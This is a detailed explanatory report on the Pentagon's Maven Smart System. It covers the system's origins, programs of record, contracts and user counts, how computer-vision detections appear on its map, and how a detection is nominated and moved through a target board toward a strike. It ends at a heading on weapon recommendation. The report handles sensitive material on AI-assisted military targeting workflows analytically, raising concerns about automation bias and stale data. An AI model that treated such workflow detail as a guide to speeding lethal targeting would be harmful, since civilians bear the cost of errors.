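# The Maven Smart System: how machine detections are shown, nominated and approved as targets

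## What is the Maven Smart System?

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the US military's main software for viewing intelligence from many sensors on one map. Its users also review objects that AI models have picked out of images and video, and can send some of them through a chain of approvals for attack. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, builds most of it. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) classes MSS as a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Most of the public argument about MSS is over whether that person is really deciding anything.

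Every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System (MSS), according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). These eleven headquarters run American operations by region or by function. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits the software with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). MSS is also used for work other than targeting, and many of its users may never look at a target. Stanley's office is adding logistics, supply-chain and budget data to it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and the Marine Corps now files its routine situation reports through it.

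### Four things that people call Maven

The word "Maven" covers at least four different things, and it helps to follow a single picture through them.

Suppose a satellite photographs a road, and a computer-vision model trained on hand-labeled images marks part of the picture as a missile launcher. That mark is a detection, not yet a target, because no person has approved it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls this kind of detection work Maven ATR, for automated target recognition. The Maven Smart System (MSS) then shows the launcher as a box on an analyst's screen, next to whatever radar, intercepted signals and troop positions it holds for the same place. MSS runs on the Palantir Platform, Palantir's general software for combining data from many sources, according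 to unpublished company documentation that CSIS reviewed. Both the detection models and MSS came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017.

The distinction between MSS and the detection models matters most when something goes wrong. If a model labels a cement mixer as a launcher, the fault lies first with the model, which Palantir may have had no part in training. If an analyst accepts that label because the screen gave no sign that it might be wrong, the design of MSS is also at issue. We therefore can't infer much from a model's accuracy figure about how often people using MSS make mistakes, or anything from a claim about the speed of MSS about how good the models are.

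Officials sometimes mix up the names. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the government, is responsible for the computer-vision side, yet in remarks that NGA published, its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, praised "NGA Maven" for its agile user interface. Sources also disagree about whether Project Maven still exists. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) calls it "now-defunct", while CSIS treats it as ongoing. Both descriptions are defensible. DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate ‘Maven’ AI capabilities into workflows* (2023) reports that NGA had dropped the word "Project" by May 2023, but the agency continued the work.

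Ownership of MSS is also unclear. A Marine Corps message quoted in Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, describes it as a "government-owned, contractor-operated, commercial software platform" containing the department's own data and interfaces. Stanley has called it Palantir's software-as-a-service product. The two descriptions are consistent if the government owns the data and whatever contractors built specially for Maven, and rents the underlying Palantir software.

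### From watching video to choosing targets

The Pentagon created Project Maven because American drones had recorded far more video during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan than analysts could watch. In 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, Project Maven's formal name, and put Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. Cukor has since said that before tools like Maven's, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. He was recalling this rather than citing a measurement, but the complaint was fairly common.

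Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against working on military AI. Palantir joined shortly afterwards. Probasco counts at least 21 private firms involved in developing MSS, and her interviewees put the number as high as 70. A defense contractor, ECS Federal, was the integrator. It brought in companies to supply algorithms and dropped them when others did better.

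Cukor wanted to connect intelligence, which finds things, to operations, which attacks them, as well as save work for people who watch video. He found a willing partner in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and soldiers and engineers worked on MSS together during its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Over several years, the software for spotting objects also began to track targets, recommend available weapons and carry requests for approval.

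In 2022 the Biden administration split the program. NGA took the imagery work, including building computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licenses and managed the text-processing functions. Some duties went to the undersecretary of defense for intelligence and security. The formal handover to NGA slipped to early 2023 because Congress was late with the budget, according to C4ISRNet's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*. NGA also seems to have kept much of the day-to-day running of MSS, because in March 2026 the Pentagon's leadership ordered it to hand that work over.

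### Two programs of record

Sources give two dates for when Maven became a "program of record", and the dates refer to different things. The term means an acquisition program that the Pentagon has formally approved, with its own budget line and a place in the department's five-year spending plan.

NGA announced that it had designated "NGA Maven" a program of record from November 7, 2023, under a procurement route meant for software, to develop and sustain geospatial AI. The statement appears in Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023), and Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Maven's director, Rachel Martin, gave the same date to an industry audience. By NGA's wording, the status applied to the agency's geospatial AI program. However, Palantir wrote in a 2024 press release that Project Maven had become a program of record called Maven, and that Maven provides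 software capabilities for the Pentagon's command-and-control work. A reader could easily conclude from this that the Maven Smart System itself had acquired the status.

On March 9, 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, sent senior officials a four-page memo ordering them to make MSS a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, September 30. DefenseScoop obtained the memo and described it in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). CJADC2 stands for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect every sensor, weapon and commander across all the services. Feinberg ordered that a program office in CDAO take over the administration and oversight of MSS from NGA, and CSIS reports that this was to happen within 30 days. He also moved the authority to approve MSS for use on military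 networks from NGA to the undersecretary for research and engineering, and moved all MSS contracts to an existing Army agreement.

Part of the change had clearly happened by August, when CDAO had an MSS program director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury. But that same month a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options". On September 22, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as an instruction. Only Prior (2026) states outright that MSS has become a program of record, in an October stock-market item for the *Foreign Policy Journal*. The item cites neither a document nor a date, so it deserves little weight. Vincent, writing on October 20 about wider Marine Corps access, does not say whether the department met the deadline.

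Feinberg's order allowed the research and engineering office to adjust the timetable if a task threatened the delivery of MSS to the forces. Completing the order also depends partly on Congress, which must provide money for a funding line. After the November elections, the government was still running on a stopgap bill due to expire on December 11, according to *This Week in Palantalk*, a defense newsletter from Banner and Backbone. The order is confirmed and its execution is well under way, but its completion remains unconfirmed.

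Feinberg justified the change partly by promising "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability, which implies that he thought MSS could use more of both. Emelia Probasco, the CSET researcher, told DefenseScoop that MSS lacked formalized training because it did not yet have this status. Commands were already using the software in real conflicts by then. Probasco also worries that more structure may stifle what people liked about Maven, which grew quickly because it had so little. A former senior defense official told the same outlet that the military might start "doing targeting off of it" rather than using it to come up with targets that people then review. The official said such a shift would be a big deal.

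### What it costs and how many people use it

The Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for MSS in May 2024, with a ceiling of $480 million. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract would extend the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

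The Army agreement that Feinberg chose for future purchases is almost certainly the one the Army signed with Palantir on July 31, 2025. It can run for ten years and reach $10 billion, but the Army calls that sum a maximum potential value and says it has made no specific commitment, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). The agreement covers Palantir products of every kind, so $10 billion is not the price of MSS. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to widen access to MSS. CSIS puts the request at $2.3 billion, which also covers a second system, the Joint Fires Network.

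Whitworth gave the figure of 20,000 users to a reporter for Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, and CSIS dates a count of more than 20,000 to May 2025. CSIS estimates that there are now roughly 80,000. Mande and Allen started from the 2025 figure and doubled it twice for the following twelve months, based on Palantir's claim that the user base had doubled every six months for more than two years.

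That is a thin basis for an estimate, but it can be checked against later official figures. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000, according to Harper. If the 20,000 users of May 2025 doubled every six months, there would be about 50,400 in January 2026, almost exactly Mazol's number. There would be about 127,000 in September, which is compatible with "over 100,000" but probably a little high. The CSIS estimate for the spring thus falls plausibly between the two official figures. A count of close to 25,000 for March 2026 also circulates. Its origin is unclear, and it can hardly be right alongside Mazol's January figure unless it measures something narrower.

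It might, because none of these figures comes with a definition of a user. A user could be someone who holds an account, logged in once during a training class, or works in the system all day. The Marine Corps has published a count of actual use, about 5,500 Marines in one month of summer 2026, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Since October 1, every Marine command, including the reserves, has been able to give its people accounts on any network they may use. Before that, only certain commands could, and only on the secret-level network. Such a change can quickly multiply accounts without changing how many people use them. The totals also don't show how many people nominate or approve targets.

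### How the military decides on a strike without MSS

MSS moved all or many of the existing steps that lead to a strike onto one screen. The earlier example of the missile launcher, this time parked beside a farm, can illustrate those steps.

1. Analysts find it, in an image, an intercepted signal or a report from someone on the ground.
2. They identify it by comparing the first clue with other intelligence, and work out whose it is and exactly where it stands.
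3. A unit nominates it. Target nomination is the formal proposal that the military consider an object or place for attack, and it usually comes with a file of evidence.
4. Intelligence staff and military lawyers validate it: they check that the thing is what the unit believes it to be, and that the law of war and the commander's own rules allow an attack.
5. Specialists estimate the civilian harm. For a given weapon and aiming point they work out what else lies within reach of the blast and how many civilians are likely to be there at that hour. A smaller bomb or a later time may change the answer.
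6. Staff check the location against the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, places of worship and other protected sites.
7. A commander approves the attack or refuses it. The person entitled to give the order holds what the military calls engagement authority, and a high estimate of civilian deaths normally sends the decision to someone more senior.
8. A crew attacks.
9. Analysts assess the result: whether the weapon hit, whether it hit the right thing, and whether anyone needs to go back.

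In practice, staff don't always follow the steps in this order, and they repeat several of the checks as new information comes in. Probasco gives a shorter chain for the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers find, identify and locate possible targets, filter them down to the lawful ones, rank them, assign them to firing units and fire. Steps 4 to 6, which take a lot of judgment, are presumably all part of the filtering. Validation and approval are also easy to confuse. A lawyer who validates the launcher has said that an attack would be permissible, but the commander decides whether to attack it that day with a particular weapon.

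The time available depends on the kind of attack. In deliberate targeting, staff plan attacks in advance from files that they may have built over months, and each of these checks can have its own specialists and its own meeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that the military finds or confirms too late for such planning, such as a launcher that will drive away within the hour. A handful of people must then answer the same questions in minutes. MSS supports both. Hasty approval is a greater worry for dynamic targets, though a long list of prepared targets can also lead to haste if a commander wants to get through it in a day.

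Before MSS, staff carried the work between these steps by hand. According to CSIS, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Stanley has described people moving detections across eight or nine systems. Probasco calls the old process manual and full of chances for error, from collecting the data to obtaining permission. Copying coordinates from one machine to another surely invites mistakes, but at each handover someone new also looks at the case, so removing one saves time and may also remove a check.

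### Where the public evidence comes from

Much of MSS is classified, and what the public knows about it comes from people with very different reasons for talking.

Officials are the first source, and they talk selectively. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), the outlet asked all eleven combatant commands in the spring of 2026 about the move to a program of record. Northern Command and Transportation Command said they had no concerns. Most of the others declined to comment or, like Palantir, referred the reporter to the Pentagon, which cited operational security. Yet the Pentagon was also posting videos of its strikes on Iran, and in March Stanley gave a public demonstration of MSS that remains one of the best views of how the software works. A former senior defense official called it an "extended Palantir commercial"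 and complained that it left viewers believing that AI was running the war, which in the official's view it was not. A demonstration like this is decent evidence that a function exists, but it cannot show how operators behave when they are tired or when the model is wrong.

Palantir and the other contractors are the second source. Their descriptions of what the software contains are probably accurate, since their customers would notice errors, but they have products to sell, so their claims about how well it works need independent support.

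Reporters have learned more about MSS than one might expect, given that the program is secret. DefenseScoop and Bloomberg both saw Feinberg's memo, so its contents are among the firmest facts about the system. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg drew on more than 200 interviews, with opponents as well as insiders, for her 2026 book on Project Maven. But many of the most striking claims in this kind of reporting come from unnamed sources.

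Think tanks have published the most detailed work, but it also has gaps. Probasco's team at CSET interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She does not attribute the quotations, and she leaves out details of MSS and its application because she considers them inappropriate to publish while the military is using the system. Her study therefore covers how MSS came about well, but has little on what an operator does with a doubtful detection. Nearly everyone she interviewed had also helped to build or run the system.

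Mande and Allen at CSIS describe functions that CSET left out, but they rely on the unpublished Palantir documents for several of them, and readers cannot check those documents. They also assert that MSS can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" but offer no measurement of either. They quote the CSET study for what they call the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, so on that point the two leading independent accounts of how much MSS helps rely on the same set of interviews.

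## What does an operator see on the screen?

The operator sees a map, which Katrina Manson of Bloomberg compared to Google Earth in Fresh Air's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026). She said some people had described it to her as "Windows for war". According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley calls the map a "common operating picture", the military's term for a display that gives everyone the same view of which forces are where.

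Much of what the public knows about this screen comes from demonstrations. Probasco reprints a screenshot from an Army newsletter. Rozouvan's Janes article, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, includes a photograph of an Alaska National Guard member demonstrating the interface in July 2025. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the 18th Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration in about 2023. The military or Palantir arranged each of these demonstrations, and an operator working a night shift with a poor connection may see something less tidy.

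### Boxes, dots and layers

When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in satellite or drone footage, a yellow box appears around it, according to CSIS. Press accounts from 2024 also describe blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike places such as schools and hospitals. The map can also show ships, aircraft movements and supplies, and users can switch between sensor types without leaving it. An operator who doubts a yellow box in a photograph could therefore check radar images of the same spot, if the system has any.

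A place has a blue outline only if someone has entered it in a database. If a small clinic is missing from the no-strike list, it has no outline, and the operator can't tell from the map whether staff checked the building or never recorded it. Similarly, an empty patch of map may mean that no enemy is there or that no sensor has covered the area recently.

According to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Colonel Cukor originally wanted something simpler, a digital map with a white dot that a user could click to get a coordinate for use against a target. He hoped Google would build it, and after Google left he took the idea to Palantir. Palantir was reluctant at first because it saw itself as a data-analysis company and didn't want to make pretty interfaces. The white dot seems to have been kept. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson describes the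 present system as a map with white dots that hold the elevation, the coordinate, what is there, and whether it is friend or foe.

It isn't entirely clear how the white dots relate to the yellow boxes. It's probable that the box goes around an object in a picture and the dot marks the same object on the map, where a launcher would be too small to outline.

A dot also looks equally exact however the military found the location. A good satellite image may fix a launcher to within a few yards, while an intercepted radio signal may only place a transmitter somewhere in a village, but both coordinates can be written to the same number of digits. Other military software draws a circle or an ellipse around an uncertain position. MSS may do so too, but Manson's description doesn't mention it.

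### From a picture to a mark on the map

When a satellite photographs the missile launcher parked beside the farm, the computer-vision model returns a rectangle around it, given as positions in the picture, and a label from a fixed list. Detectors of this type normally also return a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the object matches the label. Software then uses the satellite's position and camera angle to calculate where on the ground the rectangle lies. Maven's models may differ in detail, but any system that turns pictures into coordinates has to do something similar.

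Detections can also be produced outside MSS. The contractor Everforth ECS (2026) advertises, as part of its Maven work, a web-based tool that takes in data, runs AI models on it and exports the resulting detections into other people's workflows. A display that receives these detections gets the box and the label, but it gets the score, the name of the model and the time of the picture only if the exporting tool sends them.

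Video is harder for software to mark than still pictures. Each second of video contains many frames, and Project Maven's first algorithms assessed each one separately. They might find a man in one frame, lose him in the next and find him again, so the marks flickered. Manson told Hendrix that drone analysts in Somalia were so distracted by the flickering, and by the software marking everything, that they soon stopped using it. The Maven team then sent someone to work alongside them. Among other things, they had to decide whether the software should draw a box around an object or cover it with a colored blob. A blob might hide whether a person was carrying a weapon or shopping on his shoulder.

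The flicker also gave the analysts a crude sign that the model was unsure, since an obvious truck would presumably have stayed marked from frame to frame. Steadying the marks makes the display much easier to use, but it removes that sign unless the designers add another.

The list of labels also limits what an operator can learn from a mark. Microsoft, which supplied one of the early models, found finer categories too difficult to distinguish and settled on two, people and vehicles. A weapon on someone's shoulder can take up as little as three pixels, according to Manson. A model with those two labels would have marked a launcher and a farmer's tractor identically, and it couldn't distinguish a man from a child, which the law of war may require an attacker to do. Manson stresses that this early case doesn't represent today's models, which the military expects to pick out particular kinds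 of equipment. But an operator still needs to know what is on the list, because a model with no label for a cement mixer may well give it the nearest label it has.

### The ontology

Once the launcher has a label and a location, MSS connects it to other military information about that place. Palantir's software does this with what the company calls an ontology, a shared model in which each thing an organization deals with is an object with properties and links to other objects.

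Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts from Manson's book how Cukor worked in Afghanistan soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He had Excel tables with the names of al-Qaeda targets and PowerPoint diagrams of the connections between people. If a name changed in the table, someone had to remember to change the diagram too. An ontology instead has one object for each person, and every table, map and diagram draws on it.

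For the launcher, the object might have properties such as its type, its coordinate and when it was last seen. It might also have links to the satellite picture, an intercepted signal from the same field and the missile unit that owns the launcher. An analyst who clicks on the mark could then follow these links. These details are illustrative, since Palantir's public material mostly describes the ontology in general terms. Palantir says the ontology in its commercial product represents an organization's decisions as well as its data. In MSS, this would presumably mean that a nomination or an approval attaches to the launcher just as a photograph does.

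Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, describes a "Maven Ontology" and names the tools that sit on it: Gaia for the map, and Maverick and Target Nexus for identification. The article is commentary, so it is weak evidence for these names. It complains that analysts no longer interpret raw feeds and instead work with objects the software has already structured. This is somewhat overstated, since CSIS describes users moving between the sensor views themselves. But a person or a rule in the software still has to decide that an intercepted signal and an object in a photograph belong to the same launcher. If the signal really came from a truck half a mile away, the operator sees one launcher with two sources behind it, when there are really two objects with one source each. This mistake is hard to notice because it makes the evidence look stronger.

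Some marks on the map may not come from images. Defense One (2026) reports that MSS generates targets partly by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's military databases. The map could therefore show a building that an analyst entered in a database years ago alongside a launcher that a satellite photographed that morning.

### How many data sources?

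In 2024, MSS drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The figure comes from Manson's reporting, and CSIS repeats it. On Fresh Air in March 2026, Manson said that a figure of more than 160 had been given at a public event. By May, GZERO Media (2026) had cited her for more than 179, and unnamed industry sources told CSIS that the total had grown significantly since 2024. None of them gives a later exact figure or explains what counts as one source, so a single satellite company could be one source or several.

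The number of sources is a poor measure of how well MSS covers any particular place. Perhaps three of the 179 have anything on the farm, and two of those might be repeating the same original report. An operator who counts those two as separate confirmations would be more confident than the evidence allows.

### Different users see different screens

MSS can limit the data each person sees and adapt the layout to their job or clearance, according to Probasco. This helped NATO members take part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, since the Americans could share the map without sharing all the secret information behind it. Palantir's unpublished documents also describe a feature that tracks foreign disclosure rules and automatically sends permitted material to partner networks, according to CSIS.

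The screen can also be a phone or tablet. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports trials in which a soldier on the ground used one to approve targeting information and pass it on. She was writing about the Palantir Platform in general and doesn't say that American units use MSS this way in combat. A phone has less room for supporting evidence than a large monitor.

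Any system that handles secrets needs something like role-based views, but they make the term "common operating picture" slightly misleading. An analyst may see the intercepted conversation that makes the launcher suspicious, while an allied officer sees only a dot labeled hostile. It is more worrying if the hidden report casts doubt on the label. It is unknown whether MSS shows users when it is withholding information about a mark.

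### How analysts confirm or correct a label

According to CSIS, people remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels that AI models produce, and they can do so on the same MSS screen in a process it calls "quick and straightforward". At this point the analyst is only agreeing that the object is a launcher.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which an AI program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the selection. They decided it was right, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

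The soldiers in that exercise had to agree or disagree with an answer they could already see. The software could instead have shown them the picture without a label, asked them what it showed, and then compared their answer with the model's. That would be slower, and unnecessary for the many easy cases, but the two answers would be independent. Showing the label first risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A compromise would be to hide the label in a random sample of cases. The accounts by CSIS and OODA Loop don't suggest that MSS does this, but neither discusses the design in such detail.

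Reviewing the yellow boxes also catches only false detections. An analyst can throw out the cement mixers this way, but won't find a launcher that the model missed, because it has no box. Finding it would take someone watching the footage itself, which is the work Maven was supposed to spare analysts. People watching footage miss things too. The first breakthrough in Somalia came when an algorithm spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen.

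It is less clear what happens after an analyst rejects a label. The correction could remove the mark from that analyst's screen, change it for everyone, or go back to the developers as training material. Some feedback certainly reached the developers. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that they worked with its developers to improve it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American staff telephoned companies including Microsoft and Amazon for better models and had them retrained overnight. But these examples of people noticing problems and contacting developers don't show that MSS records each rejection, or that anyone counts how often analysts reject a given model's labels.

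### What would a reviewer need to doubt a mark?

Suppose the object beside the farm is a cement mixer, and a tired analyst has a minute to look at the yellow box around it, labeled "launcher". A few pieces of information would help the analyst catch the mistake.

The most obvious thing to show is the model's confidence. An analyst who saw that the model gave a label a score of 0.55 would have reason to look again. The score is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 boxes scored at 0.9 turn out to be right. Calibration can fail when conditions change. Engineers trained the early Maven models on images from the Middle East, and the models then struggled to identify Russian tanks in the snow. In unfamiliar conditions, a model may give high scores to wrong answers, so a good display would also warn the analyst when an image is unlike the model's training images.

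MSS may well show a score, but public descriptions don't confirm it. CSIS doesn't mention one in its explainer, and Manson didn't include one when she listed for Democracy Now! what a white dot contains. These omissions are only weak evidence that MSS shows no score, since both were summarizing for a general audience. Detection software also normally hides marks that score below a cutoff, which someone has to choose, and nothing is publicly known about this setting in MSS. A low cutoff fills the screen with false detections, as in Somalia, and a high one hides real launchers. An operator who doesn't know the cutoff can't judge how far to trust a field that shows no marks.

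The age of the picture matters nearly as much, because a launcher can drive away or a family can move into an empty house after the image is taken. Military imagery ordinarily carries the time of capture, so MSS users can probably find it. It is less clear whether the time stays visible beside the mark or sits in a record that the analyst has to open. Palantir's documents, as CSIS quotes them, promise a "live, synchronized view". Synchronized means that users see the same thing at the same moment, and live presumably means that the map updates as data arrives, but neither guarantees that the data is recent. The updating has also failed at times. In the early months of the Ukraine war, users often waited eight seconds for MSS to load because data was crossing the Atlantic as many as four times, and some of it could get lost on the way.

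Old database records are a bigger problem than old pictures because they can look permanent. In March 2026, Fresh Air reported that, according to a preliminary military investigation, outdated intelligence had probably led to the missile strike that killed more than 165 people at a girls' school in southern Iran. The Pentagon was then still investigating whether Maven had played any part. Manson pointed out that AI can't correct an old record if it has nothing else to compare it with. It would help a reviewer to know when someone last checked what the building was used for, which may be long before anyone last opened or copied the file. Neither CSIS nor Manson's published interviews establish that MSS shows this date.

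A reviewer would also want to know who or what supplied the label. An experienced analyst who has studied the site for months deserves more trust than a model that saw one blurred frame. In the version that Probasco studied, users could select which algorithms to run, so the person who ran one presumably knew which it was, but a colleague at another headquarters who saw only the result would not. This matters more as MSS takes in more outside software. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which MSS imported detections from another company's AI system. AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, reports that ten more prototypes from across Europe are to connect to NATO's version. It is unknown whether marks from different suppliers look different on the map. If they don't, a reviewer can't allow for a supplier whose model is known to be poor.

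Conflicting reports would probably help a doubtful reviewer most, but they are the hardest to display. Because MSS holds many kinds of data on one map, an analyst who suspects a mistake can look for evidence against the label without walking to another terminal. The software could also alert analysts who don't suspect a mistake by putting a warning on the mark whenever two sources disagree, for instance when the military database says "barracks" and a public map says "school". Manson raised this possibility on Fresh Air, three weeks into a war in which Central Command was relying on the system, asking what role AI could play in checking old records against something like Google Maps. It remains unknown whether MSS makes any such comparison, or whether a label that one analyst disputes looks any different on the next person's screen.

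## How does a detection become an approved target?

An analyst has agreed that the object in the yellow box beside the farm is a missile launcher. The best public view of what happens next is a talk that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave in March 2026 at AIPCon, Palantir's customer conference. In about two minutes, he went from a vehicle marked on a video feed to a report of its destruction, all inside MSS. The Pentagon's media service, DVIDS, hosts the official recording, *CDAO discusses capabilities and CJADC2 at AIPCon* (2026). Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* is a third-party transcript with captioned screenshots. The captions describing the screen are its most useful part, because the transcript has errors (Stanley's "desired end state" became "desired instance") and the commentary is promotional.

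Stanley's demonstration probably combined clips of different scenes instead of following one real vehicle. According to Flecto's captions, it opened on satellite imagery of Woody Island, which China holds in the South China Sea, and ended with an American armored car about four minutes from its target. heise online's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain* found no independently verifiable evidence for the success figures that speakers gave at the conference. The talk therefore shows which buttons exist and roughly in what order people press them, but it's much weaker evidence of how a headquarters at war uses them, or of the faster targeting timelines that Stanley (2026) described to Congress in May.

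### Left click, right click, left click

Stanley described the way to move a detection into "a targeting workflow" as "left click, right click, left click", according to Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*. In Flecto's captions, a right-click on the marked vehicle opened a menu that included "Nominate to board". The first left click presumably selects the vehicle, and the last one picks that option.

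The launcher is now on a list of possible targets. Nobody has approved an attack on it, chosen a weapon or contacted a firing unit.

The clicks seem to add a detection to the workflow rather than approve a target, though some press coverage suggests otherwise. Truthdig's subtitle says that a "few clicks" finalize the selection of a target, and the article speculates, without direct evidence, that users clicked an Iranian school into the workflow in the same way. Watson's *Killen mit KI*, from a Swiss news site, translates Stanley as saying that the clicks magically make "a target". In Flecto's transcript, the vehicle magically becomes "a detection in the workflow". The menu supports Flecto's version, because an option to nominate would be pointless if the target were already approved.

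The critics are partly right, though. Watson also writes that people settle everything up to the use of the weapon with mouse clicks on the same platform, and Stanley boasted of much the same thing. The three clicks only nominate the launcher, but people who aren't identified in the demonstration take it through the remaining steps with further clicks.

It isn't clear who does the first three. Probasco describes a workflow that runs from intelligence analysts to the decision-makers who choose targets, so an analyst or someone on the targeting staff seems likely. The Kentucky National Guard describes a similar division of work in one of its artillery brigades, where AI filters the data for an intelligence analyst and operations staff then validate the result against the commander's objective.

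At this stage the software has only flagged the object for a person to look at. The person can change the label, ignore the box or nominate the launcher as a target. If nobody does anything, it stays a mark on the map. This is a sensible default, because inattention would be much more dangerous if the system nominated every detection and left people to remove the bad ones.

### What goes into the entry

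MSS holds these entries in the Target Workbench, where users list, rank, approve or reject targets and send them on. Palantir publishes documentation on a Target Workbench for programmers who want to connect other software to it. The documentation covers Palantir's general defense software rather than MSS, and the military's version may differ, but it is far more specific than anything officials have said.

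According to Palantir's *Create a Target*, a new entry needs only a name, a board, a column on that board and security markings. The location, description and everything else are optional, so an entry could exist before anyone has put together the usual file of evidence. The demonstration's menu uses the word "nominate", but Palantir names the first default column "draft", which may describe the new entry better.

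A fuller entry could hold the launcher's type, its military map symbol, a link to its object in the ontology and several aimpoints. The location can be a fixed coordinate, or it can follow a track and update if the launcher moves. The entry also has a field for the location's possible error in meters, which would help a reviewer judge how precise a dot on the map is. Whether MSS users see this figure is unknown.

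Palantir also provides an optional section for explaining how software found the target, with the name of the algorithm, its version, the time and a written reason. This would give a reviewer some of the information that the yellow box lacks, although Palantir's example includes no confidence score. The sample reason is that "unusual heat signatures" were detected in the area, which could describe a launcher or a recently parked tractor.

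The software automatically rejects invalid map symbols, tracks that belong to a different object, and requests from people without permission. These checks would not catch a cement mixer that a model has labeled as a launcher, because its symbol would be valid and its track would match.

A person may not need to make the nomination. Palantir's *Create Target*, which covers a newer version, describes the permission an outside application needs to create entries, and its example is a detection made automatically by AI and filed as a draft. In principle, a program could therefore nominate the launcher by itself. No public account shows whether the military allows this in MSS. If it does, the sensible default described above no longer applies, and the first human decision comes later, when someone reviews the drafts.

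Entries can also change after people have looked at them. Palantir's listed operations for its Target Workbench include modifying or deleting a target and adding or removing the intelligence attached to it. If a lawyer reviews the launcher and a colleague then corrects its coordinate, moving it 200 yards closer to the farmhouse, the lawyer's opinion may no longer hold. A good system would flag the change or cancel the earlier review, and it would be useful to know whether MSS does either.

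### The status board

Entries appear as cards on a board with columns. According to Flecto, the columns in the demonstration were headed deliberate, dynamic, pending pairing, paired, in execution, pending BDA and complete. Pairing means matching a target with a weapon, and BDA is battle damage assessment.

"Deliberate" and "dynamic" are probably two alternative places for a card to start, although Flecto presents the columns as one sequence. A target planned months ago doesn't turn into a dynamic one as the work progresses. The launcher could drive away within the hour, so its card would start under "dynamic" and then wait under "pending pairing" until someone matched the launcher with a weapon.

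Palantir's *Create Target Board* has different default columns: identified, prioritized, in coordination, in execution and complete. Units can evidently arrange their own boards, so it is risky to draw conclusions from one demonstration. Neither version has a column for validation, legal review or approval, though "in coordination" might cover all three. On the demonstration board, the move from "paired" to "in execution" matters most because approval has to happen between those two columns.

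"Every single column produces a different type of decision-making process," Stanley said, in Flecto's transcript. Palantir's documentation, however, describes changing the column as one ordinary operation. The board can show that somebody moved the launcher's card to "in execution", but whether a commander made a decision first depends on who has permission to move the card and what the unit requires before they do.

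There is also no column for rejected targets. According to Probasco, Army leaders treat dismissing a target as a decision in its own right, so staff must handle rejections some other way, perhaps by filing them under "complete" or deleting them. Deleting them would be a loss, because a list of rejected targets, with reasons, would be one of the best ways to find out how often the models and analysts are wrong.

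The software also helps decide which card people look at first. Palantir's *Create High Priority Target List* lets staff specify which kinds of target matter most in a given area and when to attack them, for example as soon as someone finds them. The software compares the subtype on each entry with this list and uses the match to help set the entry's priority.

If the commander has put missile launchers at the top of the list, our launcher moves ahead of other detections, and so does a cement mixer that a model has mistaken for a launcher. A real launcher labeled as a tractor would stay near the bottom, if it got onto the board at all. The ranking thus makes some of the model's errors more urgent, and people have the least time to examine urgent cases.

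### How the software recommends a weapon

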